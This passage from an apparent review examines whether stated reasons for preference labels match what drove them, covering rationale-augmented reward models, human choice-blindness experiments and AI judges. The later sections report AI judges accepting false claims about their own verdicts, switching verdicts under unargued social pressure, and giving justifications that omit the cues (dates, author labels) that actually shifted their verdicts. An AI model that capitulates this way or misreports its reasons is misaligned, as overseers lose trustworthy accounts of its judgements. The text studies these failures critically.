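| Number of the better answer | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |
| Nothing (no extra training) | 84.0 | 70.2 | 86.0 |

Adding explanations lowered the overall score by about two points compared with using the number alone. Most of the loss came from maths and code, which had little in common with the training pairs. On close calls in ordinary chat, which most resembled the training pairs, the version with explanations scored two points higher. Using only one person's explanation for each pair, instead of several people's, lowered the score on close calls from 82.2 to 71.7.

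Reward models that scored each answer separately did better than all of these. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model scored 91.5. Wang and colleagues raised this to 92.7 by using the strength of each preference, m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

penalty = −m log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Weighting pairs by how much better annotators judged the preferred answer to be raised the score by about a point. Under this weighting, a pair with a much better answer counts three times as much as a close one. Asking annotators for their reasons brought no overall gain, and their ratings by attribute also added little. A reward model trained to predict all five attributes scored 92.4, while one trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0.

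Small differences in these scores mean little, because the researchers saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one that scored highest on RewardBench itself. They warn that a larger dataset, or one with more structured explanations, might give a different result. They suspect that the model learns why an answer is better more effectively on its own than by imitating people's explanations.

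An annotator could explain a choice accurately in words that are hard for a language model to learn from, so the disappointing scores are not evidence that the annotators' explanations were unfaithful.

### Reasons written by a model

Machine-written reasons are much cheaper than human-written ones. In *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) took existing labels, asked a language model to explain each one, and trained a chatbot on the labels and explanations together.

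They start from the probability of seeing both a label and a reason, given the prompt. By the rules of probability, this is the probability of the label multiplied by the probability of the reason given the label. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the training penalty for each pair has two parts:

penalty = −log σ(β · lead) − γ log π(reason | prompt, answers, label)

The first part is ordinary DPO. The lead is how much training has raised the log probability of the preferred answer, minus the same figure for the rejected answer. β sets how strongly the lead counts. In the second part, π is the probability that the chatbot being trained would write this reason when asked to explain this label. Training raises that probability, and γ sets how much it matters.

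The main experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, which wrote the reasons and was then trained on them. GPT-4o compared the answers of the trained chatbots with those of the same model before preference training. On the Orca dataset, DPO levelled off at a win rate of about 60 percent after 9,000 pairs. With reasons, the chatbot reached that level after 3,000 pairs and eventually passed 66 percent. When GPT-4o compared the two trained chatbots' answers directly, the one trained with reasons won more than 60 percent of the time on both Orca and UltraFeedback.

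The chatbots trained with reasons also wrote shorter answers. The DPO chatbot's answers were more than five times as long on Orca and about 60 percent longer on UltraFeedback. The preferred answers in UltraFeedback were longer on average than the rejected ones, so the labels probably didn't cause the shorter answers. The cause may be the model that wrote the reasons, since it often praised answers for being concise.

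Just and colleagues also checked whether the content of the reasons mattered. They shuffled the reasons so that each pair had one written for a different pair, and trained another chatbot on the result. It won less than 1 percent of comparisons with the chatbot trained on the original reasons. A chatbot trained on reasons with their meanings reversed won 10 percent. Relevant reasons are clearly better than irrelevant or false ones. But learning to write nonsense can damage a chatbot, so these results exaggerate how much good reasons add compared with no reasons.

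None of this is evidence of why anyone chose an answer. The model that wrote the reasons was given the prompt, the two answers and the label. For the egg example, it might have praised A's correct storage time and useful safety advice if A was labelled the winner, or B's brevity and directness if B was. Its input would be the same whether an annotator chose A for its length or for its accuracy, so its explanation can't show which reason the annotator had. (UltraFeedback had no human annotator to explain, since GPT-4 had rated the answers.) The same objection applies to AutoRule, which extracts its rules from a model's justifications of known labels.

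The paper's mathematics has the same blind spot. Just and colleagues measure how informative a reason is by how much it reduces uncertainty about the label:

I(Z; R | S) = H(Z | S) − H(Z | S, R)

The value of a reason can be measured by how much it reduces uncertainty about an annotator's label, given the prompt and its two answers. Suppose 73 percent of annotators prefer answer A. Before seeing a reason, the uncertainty about one annotator's label is about 0.84 bits. A reason that always points to the chosen answer removes all of that uncertainty, so it scores 0.84 bits, the highest possible value. A note with only the words "A won" would score the same. The formula measures how well a reason matches the label, so any reason written to fit a known label will score well.

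### Ticked reasons for a robot

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) used reasons ticked by people instead. Annotators watched pairs of clips in which a simulated off-road robot drove around obstacles to a goal. They chose the better clip in each pair and ticked one or more reasons, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". The dataset contained 350 comparisons, with 90 percent used for training.

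The researchers trained a small neural network to predict the choices and the ticks together. Its first layer turns measurements of each step, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, into an internal summary. One output uses this summary to give the step a reward. Another uses the average summary for the whole clip to predict the probability of each tick. Training minimises the sum of three penalties:

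total = L_pref + 0.2 · L_reason + 0.001 · L_reg

- L_pref is the usual Bradley–Terry penalty, applied to the total rewards of the two clips.
- L_reason is the penalty for mistaken ticks on the preferred clip. A ticked reason that the network gave a probability of 0.8 costs −log 0.8, or about 0.22. An unticked one that it gave 0.3 costs −log 0.7, or about 0.36.
- L_reg discourages large rewards and sudden changes from one step to the next. It makes no use of the reasons. Nayak and colleagues included it because comparisons of whole clips don't determine the reward of each step, a problem that Skalse and colleagues had analysed.

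They then trained robots on the task's own reward plus the learned reward, multiplied by a weight λ. A run counted as a success if the robot reached the goal without colliding. Three people also compared the robots' routes without knowing how each robot had been trained.

| Learned reward trained on | Success, λ = 0.1 | Preferred by people, λ = 0.1 | Success, λ = 0.2 | Preferred by people, λ = 0.2 |
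|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 33.1% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices and smoothing (L_reg) | 75.0% | 68.3% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons to the choices raised all four figures. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the robot's route roughly doubled at λ = 0.1 and nearly tripled at λ = 0.2. But smoothing alone raised every figure more than reasons alone did, and it requires no extra work from annotators. Once the network had smoothing, adding reasons raised one figure and lowered the other three. Reasons did seem to help with safety. At both values of λ, the robots kept further from obstacles on average with all three penalties than with any other combination, although the experiment was small and the margins of error are wide.

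The network's predicted ticks are also weak evidence of what drives its rewards. The two outputs share a first layer, but the total penalty doesn't require them to use the same information from it. The network could predict "safe clearance" correctly while its rewards depended mostly on the length of the path. Since L_reason covers only preferred clips, the network never learns which virtues the rejected clips lacked.

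Reasons can also change the labels. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), people compare clips generated by a learned simulation and can give several safety justifications for each choice. The method combines each choice and its justifications into a single label, then trains an ordinary reward model on these labels. The justifications therefore directly influence the reward, but the labels no longer record only people's choices.

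### From people's reasons to a constitution

Written reasons can also supply the principles for a constitution. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, show why this might work better than guessing the principles from labels. In one pair from HelpSteer2, a user types "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and both answers politely ask what this means. The annotator explained the preference by tone, finding it dismissive that the rejected answer asked the user to rephrase "in English". Someone who saw only the label might conclude that the annotator wanted more detail, because the preferred answer is longer and names the unfamiliar words.

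Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI), builds half of its constitution from explanations like this one:

1. A language model rewrites each explanation as one or more general principles.
2. A program groups principles with similar meanings. Unlike ICAI, it sets how similar they must be, instead of fixing the number of groups in advance.
3. A language model summarises the most central principles in each group.
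4. A language model applies each summary to the labelled pairs, and the program keeps the five that predict the labels best.

The score in step 4 divides the number of correct predictions by the number of relevant pairs plus nine. A principle that is right on all nine of its relevant pairs scores 0.5, while one that is right on 900 out of 1,000 scores 0.89. The added nine prevents a principle from scoring highest through a few lucky matches.

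The other half comes from PRISM, whose participants described in a survey how AI systems should behave in general. A language model splits these statements into separate principles, and the program keeps five principles from the groups whose members are closest in meaning. Bell and colleagues added this half because certain concerns rarely come up in ordinary conversations. Words about safety appeared in 2.5 percent of the HelpSteer2 explanations and 10.7 percent of the PRISM statements. For fairness, the figures were 0.7 and 11.5 percent.

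They then ran ICAI on the HelpSteer2 labels to produce another ten principles, and showed both constitutions to 51 people. Of these, 41 personally preferred the GCAI constitution and 10 preferred the ICAI one. Participants also preferred the GCAI constitution for governing AI across the United States, by 40 to 10 with one tie, and rated it higher for moral grounding, by 43 to 2 with six ties.

The survey can't separate the effect of the annotators' reasons on this result from that of the PRISM statements. The ICAI constitution is almost entirely about style, with principles such as "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer." The GCAI constitution also covers false information, harm and bias. Across the two questions about preference, 70 responses mentioned safety, ethics or fairness, and all 70 favoured GCAI. Bell and colleagues had used PRISM to find these concerns. A fairer test of the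 reasons would compare the five principles from people's explanations with five that ICAI had inferred from the same labels.

The advantage also disappeared when another 50 people rated principles one at a time. They showed no significant preference for either method's principles, and the only clear difference was that they rated ICAI's as fairer. Bell and colleagues conclude that people judge a constitution by how its principles work together. A simpler explanation also fits the ratings. Few people would object to "Provide helpful, relevant information to the user", and they may notice that a list leaves out harm only when they compare it with one that covers it.

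Bell and colleagues also trained a copy of Mistral-7B on each constitution. The two copies scored almost the same on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (62.4 percent for GCAI and 62.1 percent for ICAI), and on BBQ, a test of social stereotyping (42.3 and 42.7 percent). The choice of constitution mattered more for safety. After giving the copies 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the researchers judged that 11 percent of the GCAI copy's answers contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37 percent of the ICAI copy's.

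If people approve of a constitution, that is a good reason to consider using it, but it doesn't show that the constitution describes their choices or anyone else's. Someone who always votes for the longer answer may sincerely prefer a constitution about honesty. The survey participants hadn't labelled the HelpSteer2 pairs, and the PRISM half of the constitution wasn't meant to explain those labels.

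Bell and colleagues believe that written reasons bring the principles closer to what the annotators had in mind, though they accept that several constitutions could still explain the same labels equally well. Step 4 gives some protection against stated reasons that didn't drive the annotators' choices, because even a reason that many annotators mention scores badly if it doesn't predict those choices. But it can't catch a stated reason that usually favors the same answer as the real one. If accurate answers are nearly always longer, "select the more accurate answer" will predict the labels well, even if the annotators who wrote about accuracy chose by length.

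## Do annotators know why they chose?

Annotators who choose by length but cite accuracy as their reason may believe what they write, because people can't always observe what swayed them and sometimes have to guess. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s by secretly changing something that affects people's choices, or the outcome of those choices, and then asking for their reasons.

### Reasons that people supply afterwards

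*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a shop survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when giving a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

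In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Learning the pair "ocean–moon" was meant to make them think of Tide. Across eight such questions, the memorised words doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could recall the word pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box.

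People can also reverse cause and effect. Students watched one of two versions of an interview with a teacher, who acted warmly in one and coldly in the other. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, yet most students who saw the cold version found them irritating. These students said that these features had made them like him less, when their dislike had made the features seem irritating. An annotator who dislikes an answer's tone could similarly give it a low rating for correctness, then cite correctness as the reason for rejecting it.

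Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain their choices by applying a theory of what usually causes such choices. Their evidence is that people who had only read about an experiment predicted much the same influences that its participants reported. An annotator's stated reason may therefore be the guess a stranger would make after reading the two answers. Such guesses could account for part of the 60.4 percent match that Movva and colleagues found between annotators' explanations and the features of the answers.

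A guess can still be right. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to report an influence accurately when it is noticeable and seems a plausible cause. For example, an annotator who rejects the egg answer because three weeks is dangerously long will probably give that reason, while one who picks an answer because it is on the left probably won't mention its position.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the shoppers in the survey may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that in some of the experiments another influence may have mattered more than the one they were studying. They also accept that people might do better if trained to observe their own thinking or interrupted in the middle of a decision.

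### When self-reports are reliable

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, defend self-reports on the grounds that people can report what they were paying attention to at the time. Errors arise when a researcher asks about something the person never attended to, because the person then has to infer an answer instead of remembering one. On this account, the shoppers could have reported any thoughts they had about the fabric, but not the effect of a position they hadn't thought about.

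How well people can explain their choices also depends on when and how they are asked. People who think aloud during a task report what is in their minds as they work. People asked after many similar trials remember individual decisions poorly, and some steps have become automatic. A general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" makes this worse, because people have to summarise what they remember and may fill the gaps with what seems likely.

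Annotators should therefore give more reliable reasons if they think aloud while reading both answers than if they explain their choices for a whole batch at the end of the day. Ericsson and Simon argue that thinking aloud changes how people think only if the instructions call for information they wouldn't otherwise attend to. But they also warn that, for many activities, people may not have access to their reasons.

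*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a more recent philosophical defence of introspection, argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that introspection is only supposed to reveal the process. If this is right, the shoppers may have described their deliberation correctly. But that wouldn't help a developer who wants the operative reason, which is by definition a cause of the choice.

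### Explaining a choice they didn't make

The stockings survey shows a mismatch across a group, but it can't identify which individuals gave a wrong reason. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to do so. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

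People noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13 percent. Counting the swaps they mentioned later, they noticed at most 26 percent. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. Their explanations for swapped photographs were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for their real choices.

Some of these explanations couldn't have been true, such as saying they chose a woman for her dark hair when the woman they originally chose was blonde. Others fitted only the original choice, such as praising a woman's smile when the woman in the photograph they were now holding looked solemn. The researchers call the failure to notice the swap *choice blindness*. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) present it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work.

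*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the experiment with preference labels. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After some choices, a new page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

Participants didn't report the swap in 91 percent of the 200 trials. Several language models classified each justification by which of the two answers it described. Their input didn't include whether the participant had reported the swap. Wu then checked the classifications by hand.

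| Justification | Trials | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the swap | 18 | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Describes the swapped answer | 42 | 21.0% | Praises a list of steps that only the swapped answer contains |
| Describes the original answer | 69 | 34.5% | Praises details about Columbus that only the original contains |
| Generic | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

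The second row is the clearest evidence of invented reasons. One participant chose an answer that explained Lucifer's title of "morning star" by its association with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which claims that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised this answer as "specific and accurate", a detailed reason that can't have produced the original choice.

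The third row is more encouraging, because these participants justified the answer they had actually chosen even though a different one was in front of them. Wu interprets this as a form of implicit detection, but the participants may instead have written from memory without reading the page closely. In either case, their stated reasons had some connection to the original choice and may even have been faithful. The generic justifications would fit almost any answer, so they provide little evidence either way.

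### What the 91 percent means

The experiment tests whether people keep track of a choice well enough to explain it, which they could fail to do even if they had chosen carefully. The swap happened after each participant had chosen, and real annotation systems don't secretly exchange the answers, so the 91 percent is not an error rate for preference labels.

Suppose an annotator picks the answer about Venus because it seems better informed, then goes on to the next page and forgets which answer they picked. They still had a reason for the choice, and might make it again a week later. Wu didn't repeat any comparisons to test this, and lists doing so as future work.

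The design also made swaps easy to miss. The answers were unfamiliar texts of 50 to 500 characters, and the justification page showed only one of them, without its original letter. Wu notes that professional annotation platforms often keep both answers on screen. But having to write a justification may have made participants read more carefully than annotators who only click.

Some participants may also have noticed swaps without saying so. Nine people who had reported no swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire at the end. They may have assumed it was a glitch, or the question may have made them suspicious in hindsight. Eleven people made all 18 reports, so the margin of error of about four points, which seems to treat the 200 trials as independent, is probably too narrow. The study had only 50 participants and used one website, so the exact rate could be quite different among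 professional annotators.

Wu's experiment is most relevant to studies that collect reasons after the choice, such as *DesignPref*, where the designers could see their earlier choices. In much the same situation, some of Wu's participants wrote convincing explanations for answers they had rejected.

### AI judges and false memories

Wu also tested 15 language models as judges on 200 pairs of answers. Each model chose an answer and gave its reasons. Wu then calmly told the model that it had preferred the answer it had rejected, and asked it to elaborate.

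Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5 percent of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33.0 percent. These rates look much better than the human result, but the models' earlier choices and reasons were still in the conversation, so detecting the false claim only required checking it against that text.

In a second version, the models gave their first verdict as a label without reasons. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim in 51.7 percent of trials, up from 1.5 percent. Acceptance also rose significantly in three other models, fell in one, and stayed near zero in six. The original label was still in the conversation, so DeepSeek-R1 often agreed with a claim that contradicted its own earlier verdict.

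Wu concludes that some models caught the false claim by matching it against their earlier text, while others could reread the two answers and judge them again. Neither ability requires the model to identify what produced its first verdict. A model that rereads the answers may reach the same verdict for a different reason.

Social pressure had a much larger effect. In another version, the researcher described the model's choice correctly but called the other answer much better and suggested that the model reconsider. Across the 13 models with usable results, the median model switched 91.4 percent of the time. The researcher gave no argument that might have made switching reasonable. Many of the 15 models were older or smaller, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, so the rates may not apply to the strongest current judges.

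### How much bad labels would matter

If some labels reflect little more than a passing impression, testing the reward model might reveal it. Wu checked this by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs. He trained two small reward models on the altered data, one based on DeBERTa and one on Gemma, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels.

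The usual test is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. It changed little at first, and the Bradley–Terry model helps to explain why. Let p be the original chance that a label favours answer A, and s the share of labels swapped at random. The new chance is

p′ = (1 − s)p + s(1 − p), which means p′ − 0.5 = (1 − 2s)(p − 0.5)

If fewer than half the labels are swapped, p′ stays on the same side of 0.5 as p, so the better answer still leads, but by less. The middle column below applies this formula to an answer that originally leads by 1 point. The last column gives Wu's results for the DeBERTa model.

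| Labels swapped | Lead that was 1 point | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.9 percentage points |
| 20% | 0.57 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 0.37 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 17.4 |

Swapping about 16 percent of the labels halved the DeBERTa model's average lead. For the larger Gemma model, it took about 33 percent. The smaller leads are partly harmless, because a reward model can still rank the answers correctly with them. But real training data is limited, so some rankings also change. With 10 percent of labels swapped, the DeBERTa model reversed its ranking on 11 percent of test pairs, although two training runs on identical labels would probably also differ on some pairs.

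Wu then used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the chosen answers with a reward model trained on the original labels. Choosing this way improved the answers less as the labels got worse, and not at all when half were swapped. Yet the reward model trained on the half-swapped labels gave its choices higher scores the more answers it had to pick from, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the answers were improving. That model also tended to rank answers by length, although its labels no longer contained any information about which answer was better.

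Random swaps are a mild test, because they don't favour any kind of answer. If annotators choose by position or length when they are unsure, their mistakes could teach the reward model a specific bias. Swapping the 30 percent of pairs with the narrowest leads did far more damage than swapping the 30 percent with the widest. Wu suspects that real mistakes cluster in these close pairs, but his evidence comes from the AI judges, which accepted false claims more often when their first preference was "weak". In this study, "weak" meant only that the preference disagreed with the human label.

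### Answers without opinions

A label can also lack a lasting reason because the annotator had no settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is common, especially for questions about values. They draw on survey research from the 1960s, in which many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Researchers call these responses *non-attitudes*. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

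A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. It reflects something the person cares about, but it may change when the question draws attention to something else. Ghafouri and colleagues also count measurement artifacts, such as ratings from people who misread the task, and genuine preferences, which stay fairly stable. They propose four checks:

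- **Time:** does the annotator judge the same item the same way on another day?
- **Wording:** does the judgement survive a rephrasing that keeps the meaning?
- **Order:** does it survive swapping the positions of the two answers?
- **Related items:** does the annotator take similar positions on different questions about the same value?

One check isn't enough. A shopper who always chooses the stockings on the right would pass the first check if the display stayed the same, but would fail the third. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" could pass all four checks, but their labels would disagree with those of a colleague who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", even if the two valued the same things.

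Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first check to PRISM, where annotators scored answers from 0 to 100. They found 44 cases in which the same person had given identical answers from the same model scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one of the constructed-preference cases, an annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Such an answer might seem balanced on one day and evasive on another.

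The researchers looked only at inconsistent ratings and classified them by their own judgement, so these figures don't mean that 57 percent of all PRISM ratings are non-attitudes. A score can also change because the annotator uses the scale differently, even if they would still prefer the same answer in a direct comparison.

The second check used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. When two prompts meant the same thing, the same person's ratings of them differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. One annotator rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm and a reworded version 0. This part of the study used only seven pairs of prompts, three of them equivalent in meaning.

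Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that inconsistency isn't just random noise. The limits of the scale may explain some of this difference, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The changed verdicts show that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the new verdicts are better. The researchers acknowledge that it is still unknown whether this filtering would improve a reward model.

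### The annotator's state

An annotator's preferences may also shift with fatigue or distress. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to look for this. They add the annotator's state, s, to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B in state s) = σ(r(A, s) − r(B, s))

A dataset contains labels from annotators in many different states of mind, so a reward model learns their average preference. If a fraction f of the labels come from annotators under strain, and strain changes the chance of preferring answer A by δ, the average changes by f × δ. Suppose 20 percent of labels come from strained annotators, who are 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a very reassuring answer. The overall preference for that answer would rise from 50 to 53 percent, which gives it a reward lead of about 0.12 in log-odds.

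Collecting more labels from the same workforce won't remove this shift, because it always goes in the same direction. Shared working conditions also make the labels correlated, so they carry less information than the same number of independent labels. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and labels within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators.

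Training can then magnify a small lead. In the standard formula, a lead of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the reassuring answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

All these numbers are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data showing that the effect exists. The evidence that annotation work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation, where people see violent and abusive material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that strained annotators will increasingly favour answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional support, and that models trained on their labels will show this style mostly in conversations about distress.

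The most direct test would follow each annotator over time. The hypothesis would gain support if annotators' preferences drift as they see more distressing material, and the drift remains after accounting for changes in topic, instructions and the models being compared. Developers hold most of the necessary records. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot study that would measure the style of three public Tülu 3 models. It can test their measurements but can't show that an annotator's state had any effect.

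Asking annotators for their reasons would probably not reveal such an effect. A distressed annotator might truthfully write "A is more comforting" without realising that they would have cared less about comfort on another day.

### Noise or no settled preference?

The opposing view is that annotators have stable preferences and that labels are noisy measurements of them. Averaging over many labels reduces the effect of random mistakes, and more complex models can account for unreliable annotators or difficult pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many choices between clearly better and worse answers probably rest on stable preferences. They also accept that someone who picks A in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference for A that is worth learning.

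Inconsistency alone isn't enough to tell which of the two views is right. If a person has a stable preference that leads them to choose A 75 percent of the time, two independent labels on the same pair will agree 62.5 percent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). If they chose at random, the labels would agree 50 percent of the time. Over 20 repeated pairs, we would expect about 12 or 13 matches in the first case and 10 in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce.

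The pattern of inconsistency is more informative:

| If labels mostly reflect | Repeated judgements should |
|---|---|
| Stable preferences plus noise | Differ mainly on close pairs, with no consistent effect of wording or order |
| Constructed preferences | Shift in a predictable direction when the wording or context changes |
| Non-attitudes | Match about as often as chance and fail to predict the person's other choices |
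| The annotator's state | Drift with workload or recent exposure to distressing material |

All four could occur in one dataset. A person may have a firm opinion about whether eggs keep for three weeks and no opinion about which of two greetings is better.

Repeating a question tests whether an annotator's preference is stable, but not whether their stated reason for it is the real one. An annotator who always prefers longer answers could pass every consistency check and still sincerely believe they chose those answers for their accuracy. The annotator who gave the Kanye answer two different scores might have given the real reason each time, if they reacted first to its balance and then to its evasiveness.

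Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because the same annotators had judged similar prompts more than once, which is rare in the more widely used preference datasets.

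## Do AI judges report what decided their verdicts?

Researchers rarely get repeated judgements from the same person, but they can rerun an AI judge as often as they like. They can have it compare two answers, change one thing in the prompt, and run it again in a new conversation. The judge has no memory of the first run, so it can't repeat its earlier verdict just to be consistent, as a person might. If the change reverses the verdict, what they changed was part of the operative reason, and they can check whether the judge's written justification mentions it.

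Verdicts can also change by chance, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), verdicts at a temperature of 1 flipped 13.6 percent of the time on average with an unchanged prompt. Researchers can remove most of this noise by setting the temperature to zero, or measure it by repeating each run.

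Researchers can also look inside a judge if it is an open-weight model, whose internal numbers anyone can download. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) describes small programs, called probes, that read preference information from the activations of 64 such judges. On pairs designed to mislead the judge, a probe's predictions matched people's preferences clearly more often than the judge's own verdicts did. The paper doesn't settle whether the judges used this information, so finding a consideration inside a model doesn't establish that it decided the verdict.

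### Swapping the labels

A cue is information shown beside an answer but irrelevant to its merit, such as a label naming its source. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested how cues affect two judges, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash. It used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit explanations, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark.

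The researchers added an invented sentence about each answer, such as one dating the first answer to 2025 and one dating the second to 1950. They then swapped the dates and ran the judge again, keeping the answers in the same order and the temperature at zero. Other sentences attributed the answers to a human, a human expert, a language model or an unknown source. The judge had to return the number of the better answer, followed by a brief reason.

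Marioriyad and colleagues define two measures:

- The verdict shift rate is the share of verdicts that flip when the cues are swapped.
- The cue acknowledgement rate is the share of justifications that mention the cue as a reason.

Suppose the judge compares the two answers about boiled eggs. With answer A dated 2025 and answer B dated 1950, it picks A "because it gives the correct storage time". With the dates swapped, it picks B "because it is more direct". This counts as one flip and no acknowledgements, since neither reason mentions the date. Both reasons are true of the answers they describe, so someone who saw only one run would probably accept the justification. They would have to compare the two runs to see that the date mattered.

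On ELI5, GPT-4o picked the first answer in 72 of 100 pairs when the label dated it to 2025 and in 42 when the label dated it to 1950. Marioriyad and colleagues report this as a shift of 30 percent, which is the difference between the two totals, although they define the shift as a count of flipped verdicts. Any verdicts that flipped towards the older date would have cancelled out flips towards the newer one, so the actual number of flips could be between 30 and 86. Random flips should mostly cancel out too, which makes the difference a reasonable measure of the label's net effect.

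| Label favoured (net shift in points) | GPT-4o, ELI5 | GPT-4o, LitBench | Gemini, ELI5 | Gemini, LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 over 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Human over unknown source | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Human over language model | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Language model over unknown source | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

GPT-4o also favoured an expert over an unknown source by 18 points on ELI5. The acknowledgement rate was zero for both judges on both datasets with every cue. The evidence that judges prefer a language model to an unknown source is weak, because the smallest shifts amount to three or four verdicts and the paper gives no margins of error.

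Considering a date can be reasonable. A scientific explanation from 1950 may be out of date in ways that a judge can't check, and an expert's answer is more likely to be right. This could justify some of the verdicts, but a judge that relied on the date should still have mentioned it. The prompt may have discouraged judges from doing so by asking why the chosen answer was better and telling them to consider correctness and clarity. It also required the verdict before the reason, so the text of the reason can't have influenced the verdict.

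### More judges and more labels

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the experiment to six judges, again with 100 pairs from each dataset. Besides dates and sources, they labelled the supposed authors as old or young, male or female, Black or white, and educated or uneducated. These are the results on LitBench for the labels with the largest effects:

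| Judge | Newer date: net shift | Date mentioned | Educated author: net shift | Education mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama3-70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

The preferences for newer answers and human authors appeared again. GPT-4o's figures for dates are identical in the two papers, so they may come from the same runs, but the results from the other judges provide separate support. Most of these models were old by 2026, so the shifts may differ in size for current judges.

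The later results weaken the claim that judges' justifications never mention cues. On ELI5, 46 percent of Gemma's justifications and 57 percent of Qwen's mentioned the date, while 58 and 76 percent mentioned the author's education. The date still shifted Gemma's verdicts by 37 points and Qwen's by 32. Averaged over all judges and cues, the acknowledgement rate was 10 percent on ELI5 and 2 percent on LitBench, although the average shift was larger on LitBench (23 points against 18). Perhaps a story's appeal is easier to explain without mentioning the cue.

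A mention doesn't prove influence either. Qwen mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46 percent of its ELI5 justifications, but its verdicts shifted by only 3 points. Gemma mentioned it in 25 percent, with no net shift. Flips in opposite directions may have cancelled out, but there is no evidence of a consistent preference. Gender labels produced small, inconsistent shifts and no mentions.

A high acknowledgement rate by itself therefore isn't a sign of faithfulness. If the date decides 30 verdicts out of 100, a faithful judge should mention it in those 30 justifications and leave it out of the other 70. Both papers average acknowledgement over all justifications, so a rate of 30 percent could come from those 30 or from 30 others. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to check pair by pair whether mentions of the date match the verdicts it flipped.

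### When the explanation changes and the verdict doesn't

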